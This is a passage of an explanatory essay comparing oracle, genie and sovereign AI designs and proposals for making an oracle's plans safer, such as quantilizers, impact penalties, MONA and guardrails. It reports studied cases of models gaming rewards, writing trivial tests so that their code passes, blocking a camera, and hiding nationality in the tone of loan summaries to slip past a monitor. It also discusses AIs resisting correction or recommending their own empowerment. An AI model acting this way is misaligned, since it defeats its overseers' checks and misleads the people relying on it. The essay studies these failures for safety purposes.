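Bostrom first compares the precautions that each kind of system allows. Makers can "box" an oracle by confining it physically and limiting its output. They can also try to give it modest ambitions, so that it uses only certain resources and otherwise affects the world as little as possible. A genie is harder to box. Its makers could seal it in a chamber lined with explosives, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could trust such a chamber to hold a superintelligence with good tools. He also sees little advantage in using a boxed genie over asking for a blueprint, inspecting it and building the thing oneself. Neither boxing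 nor modest ambitions would suit a sovereign. If only these precautions mattered, an oracle would be safer than a genie, and a genie safer than a sovereign.

According to Bostrom, the user's ability to order a genie to stop is a largely illusory safety advantage over a sovereign. The order works after an ordinary mistake, but if carrying out the original command has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore the new one. Previews don't make a genie safer than a sovereign either, because both can offer them. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that genies have another advantage because they can ask the user questions before and during a task, but this helps only if the genie recognizes that something is ambiguous.

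The gap between a genie and a sovereign narrows further if the genie is good at understanding people. Bostrom thinks a genie should follow the intention behind a command, as an excellent butler would. But a superintelligent genie that understood its user this well could usually predict the next command, so he questions the benefit of making it wait for one.

He also argues that an oracle gives its operator great power, with little protection against foolish use. A sovereign's makers could design it to favour no person or group and to resist anyone who tried to take it over. They could tell it to do whatever is fairest, without knowing in advance whom that would benefit, which might make it easier for rivals to agree on building it. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer in the *Superintelligence 15* reading group, also feared that a would-be dictator could gain control of an oracle, and saw this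 as a reason to want an AI with enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command.

Bostrom adds that an oracle whose final goal is to answer correctly, or a genie whose final goal is to obey, has a slightly different goal from its users. With enough care this difference might never matter, but he thinks building in even a small conflict may be unwise. He concludes that the three are hard to rank by safety, and that a genie may combine the disadvantages of an oracle and a sovereign.

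The arguments for a sovereign all assume that its makers gave it the right goal, and Bostrom notes that they would have to do so on the first try. A sovereign that resists corruption may also resist people who try to fix a mistake in its goal. If its goal were the health office's criterion, it would treat an official trying to save the wetlands like anyone else trying to interfere.

### Goal-directedness and oversight

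In the same reading group, Katja Grace proposed two scales that help explain why the ranking is unclear. Goal-directedness is how far a system acts on its own preferences, and oversight is how much continuing say people have in what it does. A sovereign has a lot of goal-directedness and little oversight. A genie also pursues goals, but people give it commands. An oracle can be anywhere on the goal-directedness scale, depending on its design.

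Grace sees human direction and a machine's self-direction as rough substitutes, since the more people direct a machine, the less it needs to direct itself. She allows for exceptions, such as an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books without pursuing any particular outcome, but she expects these to work only for a limited range of tasks. Alignment, the effort to give AI the goals people want it to have, also connects the two. A machine must have goals before they can match ours, and the better they match, the less oversight it needs.

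A daily human check on an AI that does an enormous amount of work in between would be a small burden, Grace writes, but the supply of supervisors could still limit how many AIs people can run. If each AI needed an hour of attention a day, a million of them would occupy 125,000 people working eight-hour days.

On Grace's scales, an oracle's safety depends partly on how much oversight its users exercise. An office that studies every plan exercises a lot, while one that approves every plan without studying it exercises almost none and would get much the same result from a genie.

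### Who should manage the consequences?

Yudkowsky's objection to oracles in *Dreams of Friendliness* concerns consequences that nobody asks about. He imagines an AI that acts in the world and fully shares human values. It is "managing the consequences" itself, because it foresees the results of its actions, cares about the ones people care about and rejects plans that would destroy something valuable. Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle would even think about the effects of its answers, or warn the user of a loss. He points out that people have trouble controlling technologies they were clever enough to invent, and that politicians can launch nuclear weapons they could not have designed. An oracle would let people use powers that no human could have invented.

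The comparison isn't quite fair, because the acting AI has the right values and the oracle may not. An oracle with the same values could rank the drainage plan last, or warn of the dry wells on the first page of its report. A reader asked Yudkowsky whether it would be worth making the first such AI an oracle, or whether this would only add "two bits of safety" to the 50 that came from a sound theory. Each bit halves the risk, so two bits cut it to a quarter and 50 cut it to less than a quadrillionth. Yudkowsky replied that he reconsidered the idea every year or so because Bostrom thought it might be important, but he insisted that the AI's designers would still have to do all the theoretical work.

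Two bits is close to how much review reduced the risk in the earlier calculation about a hundred plans. There, 18% of faulty plans got past the readers and did harm, which is a reduction of about 2.5 bits. Since 5% of the oracle's plans were faulty, following its plans led to disaster 0.9% of the time. A genie with the same fault rate and no preview would cause a disaster 5% of the time. It would be as safe as the oracle only if at most 0.9% of its plans were faulty. An oracle is therefore safer than a genie with the same flaws, but a genie with much better values could be safer than the oracle.

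The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks people can get the benefits of very capable AI without building a single system that manages everything. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a collection of AI services, each developed for a limited task. In its example of engineering design, one component discusses with clients what they want, and another turns this into technical specifications. Others propose designs, simulate them and score the results. People and software then screen the designs before anyone builds them. The work has fixed limits on time and materials, and no component is responsible for deciding how the world should be. Drexler expects development to remove activity outside the task because it wastes resources.

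For advice, Drexler, like Karnofsky, would have an oracle score each option as if people were going to adopt it, so that it gains nothing by misleading them. The oracle could then offer every option that no other option beats, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. People, rather than the oracle, would weigh the costs and benefits and pick one.

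Such a menu can consist entirely of harmful plans. Suppose the health office's oracle measures the fall in recorded cases and the number of wetlands left. Draining every wetland stays on the menu because it brings the largest fall, 92%. Closing the clinics brings a fall of 85% and leaves every wetland intact, so it removes both the drug campaign, at 60%, and the bed nets, at 45%, from the menu. If the oracle also counts how many sick people receive treatment, the drug campaign returns. The officials need to see that third measure, but they will see it only if they know to ask for it or the oracle includes it by default.

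Drexler acknowledges this limit. He writes that scoring advice as if people will adopt it removes a reason to manipulate them, but that avoiding perverse instantiation still depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. He hopes that AI models of what people approve and disapprove of will add considerations the client forgets and filter out options with terrible side effects.

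Drexler's most persuasive example is medical research. Other writers have worried that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give one system the whole job. Cancer research involves many separate tasks, such as modelling cells, running experiments and managing projects, and reviewers, regulators, doctors and patients already have a say in it. The law requires much of this oversight, so a project without it would fail at its own task. His argument is weaker where such institutions are missing. In the malaria district, one service could predict mosquito numbers and another could schedule the diggers, and both could work perfectly without anyone calculating what would happen to the wells.

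### Is an oracle with an obedient user an agent?

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his team proposed Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They conceded that someone could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each action. They treated this mainly as misuse and proposed technical safeguards, security measures and laws against it.

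A commenter on the proposal went further, arguing that the system is an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. Another replied that whether a model is an agent depends on its training, not on what people do with its answers. A third suggested that the model might be an agent only when considered together with the way people use it.

One participant gave the best reply in the exchange, arguing that powerful agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to cause an outcome even when people try to prevent it. If people change how they respond, the agent changes its outputs to compensate. An oracle that answers by a fixed standard, such as truth, gives the same answer however people intend to respond, so people can change the outcome by responding differently. The participant excluded self-fulfilling predictions, where this does not hold.

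Suppose the health office is following the oracle's written plan, and villagers block the diggers at ten of the 30 wetlands. The plan doesn't change, so those ten wetlands survive unless somebody finds a way round the blockade. An agent with the same criterion would look for a way, perhaps diverting the rivers upstream. But the oracle may propose the same thing if the office tells it about the blockade and asks for the best next step. An oracle whose user keeps reporting back and always obeys therefore behaves like an agent. If the user follows one plan and then stops, the plan can still do terrible damage, but it won't change to overcome people's efforts to limit that damage.

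One objection to oracles is that people would ask one what code to put into a robot, then put it in. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the oracle may even recommend that people let it act. A search for the best plan covers every resource the AI's owner controls, and the AI itself is one of the most effective, so the winning plan could begin by putting the AI in charge. If plans are judged only on success, nothing counts against that first step.

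The participants also disagreed about whether training can keep an oracle from developing into an agent. The same defender of the oracle described a spectrum. At one end, a system takes many actions a second and is trained for years on a company's share price, which would almost certainly make it an agent. At the other end, developers score a system only on its answers, never on what the answers cause. A critic replied that a less agent-like method may need much more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra power might restore some of the agency. Nobody in the exchange had experiments to show which effect is larger.

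### The pressure to remove the person

Even if an oracle with a careful reader is safer, people may not keep that arrangement. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs that act will outcompete AIs that only advise. People usually want a result rather than advice on how to get it, as a driver wants directions only in order to reach the destination.

Waiting for a person also takes time, and a faster AI doesn't shorten that wait. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. As the AI gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so removing them speeds up the process by a larger factor.

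The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with help from programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

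Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think. For example, a clinical trial that adapts as results arrive can sometimes stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. More generally, an agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool wherever it can learn when not to act. This argument about ability gives no reason to expect the agent's additional actions to be safe.

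Drexler accepts part of this. He expects machines to take over decisions where speed is critical, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. But he thinks leaders will keep control of strategy, where they have time to choose and much more to lose. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options. He notes that the United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy allows for very fast retaliation.

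The malaria plan supports Drexler on speed. If the digging takes three years, a 30-day review adds less than 3%, so removing the reviewers would save almost no time. His argument is weaker when he says that a leader short of time could scan a menu of options and make a quick "gut choice". The leader would keep the authority to choose, but would be unlikely to spot the dry wells.

Competition could still push people to stop reviewing an AI's advice before acting on it. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* predicted that anyone who insisted on an AI that only gave advice would be overrun by the robot army of someone who didn't. Another replied that if AI researchers can cooperate on safety at all, they can agree to build only oracles. No such agreement exists, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI laboratories are trying to make their systems act more independently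 because it makes business sense and users want it.

### How far has AI use moved from answers to action?

Much of the public data comes from Anthropic, which studies how people use its Claude models. Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 reported that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. By November 2025, the trend had partly reversed. Anthropic reported that collaborative use, where people learn, revise or ask for feedback, had risen five points to 52% of conversations on Claude's website and app, while automated use had fallen four points to 45%. According to PPC Land, the collaborative share was 53% in February 2026. An Anthropic report on the November data found that automation still dominated among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, though PPC Land reports that it had fallen sharply there by February.

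These figures don't separate oracles from genies. Someone who asks for a complete business plan in one message counts as delegating, even though Claude only returns a document. Someone who discusses each step with a coding agent may count as collaborating, even though the agent changes files. According to these figures, though, people have not simply moved from working with AI to handing everything over.

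The movement towards action is clearer in programming. Anthropic found that the proportion of projects with activity by coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that greater ability wasn't the only cause.

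Users also let Claude Code act without asking for approval more often as they gained experience, up from about 20% of sessions among new users, The Decoder reports. Experienced users interrupted it slightly more often than new users did, so they had not simply stopped checking. The extra freedom could reflect well-founded trust in a tool that usually works, but Gwern would also predict it, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

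Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that, by default, the agent would soon stop asking users on most plans to approve each action, and an automated check would review the actions instead. In October, Anthropic extended this to new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones while Claude looks for another route. A written plan can't adapt in this way.

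In Anthropic's tests, the automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did. So removing the person doesn't always make a system less safe, especially if the person was approving requests without reading them. But a dangerous command, such as one that deletes a folder, is much easier to recognize than a harmful plan. An inspector who judged each of the health office's 30 drainage channels separately might find nothing wrong with any of them and approve them all.

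## What would make an oracle's plans safer to follow?

Researchers have proposed changes at every stage, from how people word the question to how they carry out the plan.

### Asking what would happen

The simplest change is for the health office to write its own plan and ask the oracle what would happen if the office carried it out, instead of asking what would cut malaria the most. The oracle then only predicts the results of plans that people came up with. Few officials would think of fighting a disease by closing clinics, so most of the plans they submit will be ones a sensible person might carry out.

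This protects the office only as long as it submits few plans. If an official writes a program that generates 10,000 plans and ranks them by the oracle's predictions, the office has recreated the loop in Karnofsky's program, and the plan to drain every wetland ranks first again.

The question also has to cover the right effects. Describing everything that would happen could take millions of pages, so the oracle needs a rule for what to include, such as the ten changes that residents would mind most. As with Grace's previews, this works only if the oracle has a good idea of what residents value.

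An oracle could also ask questions before it answers. The man who ate bromide might have avoided three weeks in hospital if ChatGPT had asked what he wanted the salt substitute for. The health office's oracle could run its search, compare the district under the winning plan with the district as it is now, and ask about the biggest differences, such as whether the office would accept having no standing water. An official who never thought to mention wetlands in the request could answer that easily.

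In principle, 20 yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million versions of a request, but the oracle has to choose questions that expose the fault. If it tracks changes to land and water but not to health care, it will ask about the wetlands, hear that the office wants to keep them, and recommend closing the clinics. Officials in a hurry may also say yes to every question.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

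A weak search would have missed the wetlands plan and returned the drug campaign. In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to keep some of this protection when the search is strong. Her *quantilizer* starts with a collection of ordinary plans, such as those a person would likely write. It ranks them by the criterion and picks one at random from the best fraction q, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

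Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do:

expected harm ≤ average harm of ordinary plans / q

Let a harm of 1 stand for a ruined district. If one ordinary plan in a thousand would ruin the district and the rest would do no harm, the average harm of an ordinary plan is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1.

For example, if there are 10,000 equally likely plans and ten would ruin the district, the quantilizer keeps the best 100 and picks one at random. Even if all ten harmful plans are among those 100, the chance of picking one is only 10%. If an oracle always reports the top plan, following it would ruin the district whenever one of the ten ranks first. The quantilizer's 10% limit holds however bad the criterion is, so nobody has to know what the criterion left out.

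The same arithmetic limits the benefit. Suppose one of the 10,000 plans is outstanding, and the office wants the best possible chance of getting it:

| q | Plans kept | Highest possible chance of ruin | Highest possible chance of the outstanding plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 100% | 10% |

A quantilizer therefore suits problems where a good ordinary plan is enough. Malaria may be one of them, because health workers have run many campaigns against it and know roughly how often they go wrong. For a task nobody has done, there may be no workable ordinary plans to start from. If 5% of the available plans were ruinous, the limit on harm at q = 0.01 would be 5, which rules nothing out because the harm can't exceed 1.

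MIRI gives the example of an AI that tries to reduce cancer by spreading some other fatal disease. A quantilizer is unlikely to pick such a plan because people would hardly ever write one. It is also unlikely to pick a plan that hands the job to an AI built to maximize the criterion, as long as people would find this bizarre. That second protection has weakened since 2015, because putting an AI agent in charge of part of a project is no longer bizarre.

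Quantilizers also become less safe when people use them repeatedly. Suppose the office asks for a campaign in three steps and applies q = 0.1 to each. Each step can be up to ten times as likely as in an ordinary campaign, so a particular combination can be up to 1,000 times as likely. A disastrous combination that ordinary planners would choose once in a thousand campaigns could become certain. The office would do better to apply the method once, to whole campaigns.

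Developers already use a similar method called best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the best. This makes any given answer at most N times as likely as in a single draw, so N = 100 gives the same limit on harm as q = 0.01. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), as selection becomes stricter, true quality may rise steadily, fall from the start, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. In the last case, the best setting is just before the fall, at what the paper calls the hacking threshold. The score keeps rising past that point, so officials at the health office need some other measure of quality to find the threshold.

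Experiments with robots suggest that favouring high-scoring actions without always taking the highest can be safer. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests in which a scoring program chose among 75 candidate actions. In one test condition, robots with no selection completed 43.8% of tasks safely and committed safety violations in 10.3%. Always taking the top score changed these figures to 48.7% and 7.8%, and the softer rule changed them to 53.0% and 5.2%. Very soft selection lost most of the gain, and the softer rule helped much less when the researchers added random noise instead.

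Another option is to distrust scores for unfamiliar answers. A scoring program is usually accurate on typical answers, so a very high score for a strange one may be a mistake. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score before choosing the best answer. For the health office, this would count against draining every wetland if the scoring program had seen few such schemes, but it would also count against a new vaccine.

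Adding a safety check to the search may give less protection than it seems. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses searches that pick the highest-scoring answer among those a safety check accepts. Suppose five in every 1,000 draft plans are harmful, pass the check by mistake and score higher than any sound plan. If the office takes the best of ten drafts, it gets a harmful plan about 5% of the time. This rises to 39% with 100 drafts and over 99% with 1,000. The check's error rate stays the same, but a larger search is more likely to include a harmful plan that the check wrongly accepts.

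### Penalizing side effects

Draining the wetlands changes far more than the number of malaria cases, and a search could count those changes against the plan. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the goal

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters. The AI can then have a crude goal, such as making paperclips, without anyone listing all the things it must leave alone.

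In the health office's case, u is the predicted fall in recorded cases, C. Suppose the office sets μ to 6 and estimates each plan's impact as follows:

| Plan | C | Impact R | C − 6R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets for every household | 45 | 1 | 39 |
| Drug campaign | 60 | 4 | 36 |
| Closing the clinics that test for malaria | 85 | 10 | 25 |
| Draining every wetland | 92 | 60 | −268 |

The oracle now reports the bed nets. They are worth 45 points to the office, less than the drug campaign's 60 but far better than a ruined district. But this result depends on how the office measures impact. If it counts changes to land, water and trade but not health care, closing the clinics might count as an impact of 1. That plan would then score 79, and the oracle would report it instead.

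Measuring impact is hard because every action changes the future in countless small ways. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who then swings a close election because of what he ate. They don't want to count this as a large impact, since nobody could have predicted it. They suggest comparing the predicted values of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, with and without the AI. An AI could hardly take over the world without changing some of these predictions, but a plan that dried up one district's wells might not change any.

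The comparison also needs a baseline, and the obvious choices create bad incentives. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows that if the baseline is the world as it was at the start, an AI gains by stopping people from changing anything. If the baseline is what would have happened without the AI, it can gain by undoing its own good work. In one experiment, a simulated agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back to be smashed, as it would have been without the agent. A malaria plan could lower its penalty in the same way by letting another disease kill the people it had saved. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact. In a later review, *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel still called a formal definition of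 low impact "elusive".

Setting μ is also a problem. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until something useful happens. They warn that a million steps might produce no action and the next might produce a dangerous one. For example, if the health office uses its faulty measure and lowers μ from 100, the first plan to score above zero is closing the clinics, when μ is just under 85. The bed nets don't score above zero until μ is below 45.

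An oracle raises a further difficulty, because a useful answer is supposed to have an impact. Armstrong and Levinstein propose leaving the content of the AI's message out of the penalty. The AI then has no reason to seize more computers or tamper with its surroundings, but they acknowledge that the message itself can still be very dangerous. This penalty would stop Tallinn's oracle from turning the planet into computing hardware but would not affect the wetlands plan.

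They also suggest a more limited exemption. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 shares, and people later announce whether that share did best. The penalty would compare the world where the AI's advice succeeded with one where a random choice happened to succeed. This lets the AI make success more likely, but it gains nothing from advice that succeeds by causing a market crash, since a lucky guess wouldn't have caused one. The health office could try this with a list of ordinary campaigns, but it would need a separate way to check that each one was safe.

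### Accepting only proofs

An oracle's users can also refuse any answer that a machine can't check, without changing how the oracle searches. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) treats mathematics as a natural place to start. Computer algebra systems, which solve equations and work out integrals, are already simple oracles for mathematics. Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs of general statements. Sarma and Hay want to combine the two so that an oracle's calculations come with proofs.

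If a proof passes such a check and the checker works, the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions. The user doesn't have to trust the oracle or understand its reasoning, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. This removes most of an oracle's opportunities to mislead people. But the proved statement may not match the question someone meant to ask, as the confusion over Erdős's problem showed.

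Most plans can't be proved to work because their success depends on facts about the world. An oracle could prove that if mosquitoes breed only in standing water, and if the new channels remove all standing water, then mosquitoes will stop breeding in the district. The checker can confirm the reasoning, but someone has to inspect the channels to find out whether they work. The theorem would still be valid if every well ran dry, because wells aren't part of it. As with a cancer plan, a proof of safety would need a formal statement of everything the plan must leave unharmed.

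Proofs about parts of a plan can still be useful. The office could demand a proof that the timetable never sends one nurse to two villages at once, or that the dosing program never exceeds a safe maximum for the patient's weight. Engineers already use proof assistants to verify software and hardware whose failure would do great damage. The proof about doses would rule out the poisonous combination of a drug and a dose, if doctors had supplied the right maximum.

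Sarma and Hay also warn that a narrow oracle can become dangerous inside a larger system. A more general AI might exploit any flaws in the oracle to give people answers that are hard to verify and that serve a plan they know nothing about.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Training affects which plans a model proposes. When developers reward a model for the final result of a long task, they also reinforce the early steps that led there, including any that made the result look better than it was. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to avoid this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

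Suppose a task has several steps, and step i earns a reward r_i. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, adjusts the first step to increase r_1 + r_2 + r_3 and so on. MONA adjusts it to increase only r_1 + a_1, where a_1 is a reviewer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the reviewer expects to work. If rigging a test now would increase later rewards, training gives the model no credit for that increase.

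In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. A separate model checked that each test was correct, but not that the tests covered the whole problem. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model had learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. When trained with MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

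The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarized an application, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and an applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training produced a model that averaged more than 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom it was rewarded for rejecting, in a more negative tone than Welsh ones. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

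This second result matters for anyone who relies on reading an oracle's report. Each summary looked like a fair account of the applicant's finances, and the researchers could see the hidden message only when they compared summaries of the same application with the nationality changed.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both and earn twice the reward. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the published data from one version of this test. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

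The reviewer in that version was perfect, since the researchers had calculated the right approval for every move. Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict approval from examples. In the best run, the agent didn't cheat either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The training runs were very short, so the agent may not have learned enough, and they don't show whether an imperfect reviewer would let cheating return after full training.

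MONA depends on the reviewer not seeing results. Farquhar and colleagues tried judging each loan summary by how well a fixed copy of the model made decisions from it. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy, and the cheating came back. A prediction market could have the same effect. If traders noticed the coded tone, they would correctly predict a high reward, and the reviewer would approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

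MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. An oracle that delivers a complete malaria plan in one answer has taken only one step, however many years the plan covers. The designers would have to divide the plan into pieces small enough for a reviewer to judge, and even then training would favour pieces that look good to the reviewer. If the reviewer thinks draining a wetland is harmless, the oracle will learn to recommend it. MONA does prevent a series of innocent-looking steps that together do something no reviewer had foreseen, such as moving patients' records to a new system in March so that nobody can count the cases in June.

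The method also reduces performance somewhat. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a blunder. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no reviewer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for systems whose strategies people can't follow. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still correct by watching for bad behaviour. For a plan that affects a whole district, it seems reasonable to give up a few brilliant moves for safety.

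### Estimating the harm

A second AI could examine each plan before anyone carries it out. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio's team proposed using Scientist AI, their predictor without goals, as such a guardrail. One part of the system would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause various harms, and people would decide in advance how much risk to accept. It could make its predictions as if it had no effect on the world, which serves the same purpose as hiding the answers of a counterfactual oracle.

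The design keeps several theories in play instead of relying on the most likely one. Suppose one theory of the district's groundwater has a 90% chance of being right and gives the drainage plan a 1% chance of drying up the wells. A rival theory has a 10% chance of being right and puts the danger at 95%. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.104

or about 10%. If the office had agreed to accept no more than 2%, the guardrail would block the plan. A system that used only the leading theory would report 1% and let it through.

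Bengio's team also expect Scientist AI to become safer as it gets more computing power. They would train it on a problem with a single best solution, which is the correct probabilities given the data. More computing power should bring it closer to that solution, whereas an agent trained to earn rewards may use it to find better ways of cheating.

The guardrail can only estimate the harms people ask about. If the office's list includes deaths and damage to buildings but not dry wells, the drainage plan may pass. A general question about "serious harm" leaves the predictor to interpret the term, and people may be unable to check its answer for a plan unlike any they have tried. The limit on acceptable risk is also hard to set. Any large drug campaign will probably harm a few patients through side effects, so a very strict limit would block the best plan in the malaria example.

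Scientist AI began as a research plan, not a working system. In 2026, the team added auditable software to the proposal. This software would make the office's values easier to inspect, but officials would still have to supply those values.

### Trying the plan in stages

People can also limit the damage from a bad plan by carrying out a small part of it first. Drug companies have to do this, normally by testing a new drug for safety in a small group, then looking for signs of benefit in a larger one, and only then comparing it with other treatment in a large Phase 3 trial. AI can speed up the search for a molecule, but side effects still take just as long to appear. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial had received rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another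 three to four years if all goes well.

Drug trials reveal specification failures because they measure something other than the score used to select the drug. A search may have picked a molecule for how tightly it binds to a protein, but the trial records whether patients breathe better or fall ill in some other way. Draining one wetland first would give the health office the same benefit only if it also checked the wells. If it checked only recorded malaria cases, the first stage would look like a success.

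Utah began a similar test in October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In Bostrom's terms, the system starts as an oracle and becomes closer to a genie after the 100th patient. The short list matters as much as the review because it keeps a mistake from being very serious.

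A few hundred cases can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If the AI seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would be about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such harm among the first 100 patients. If it harmed one in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500. For acne creams, Utah can accept that uncertainty and correct any fault that shows up later.

Staging is most valuable when many places are about to follow the same plan. In the example of the 1,000 towns, the shared plan has a 1% chance of ruining them all. If one town goes first and the others wait, the expected loss falls from ten towns to a hundredth of a town, but only if the harm appears before the others begin. A plan whose damage takes 20 years to appear would pass a two-year trial, and the other 999 towns would then adopt it.

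If a plan is irreversible, its first stage may commit people to the rest. The health office could test its self-spreading organism in a sealed greenhouse and learn that it kills mosquitoes, but not how it would affect every insect in the region. To find that out, the office would have to release it in one village, and from there it would spread to all the others, whether or not the villagers had agreed to a second stage.
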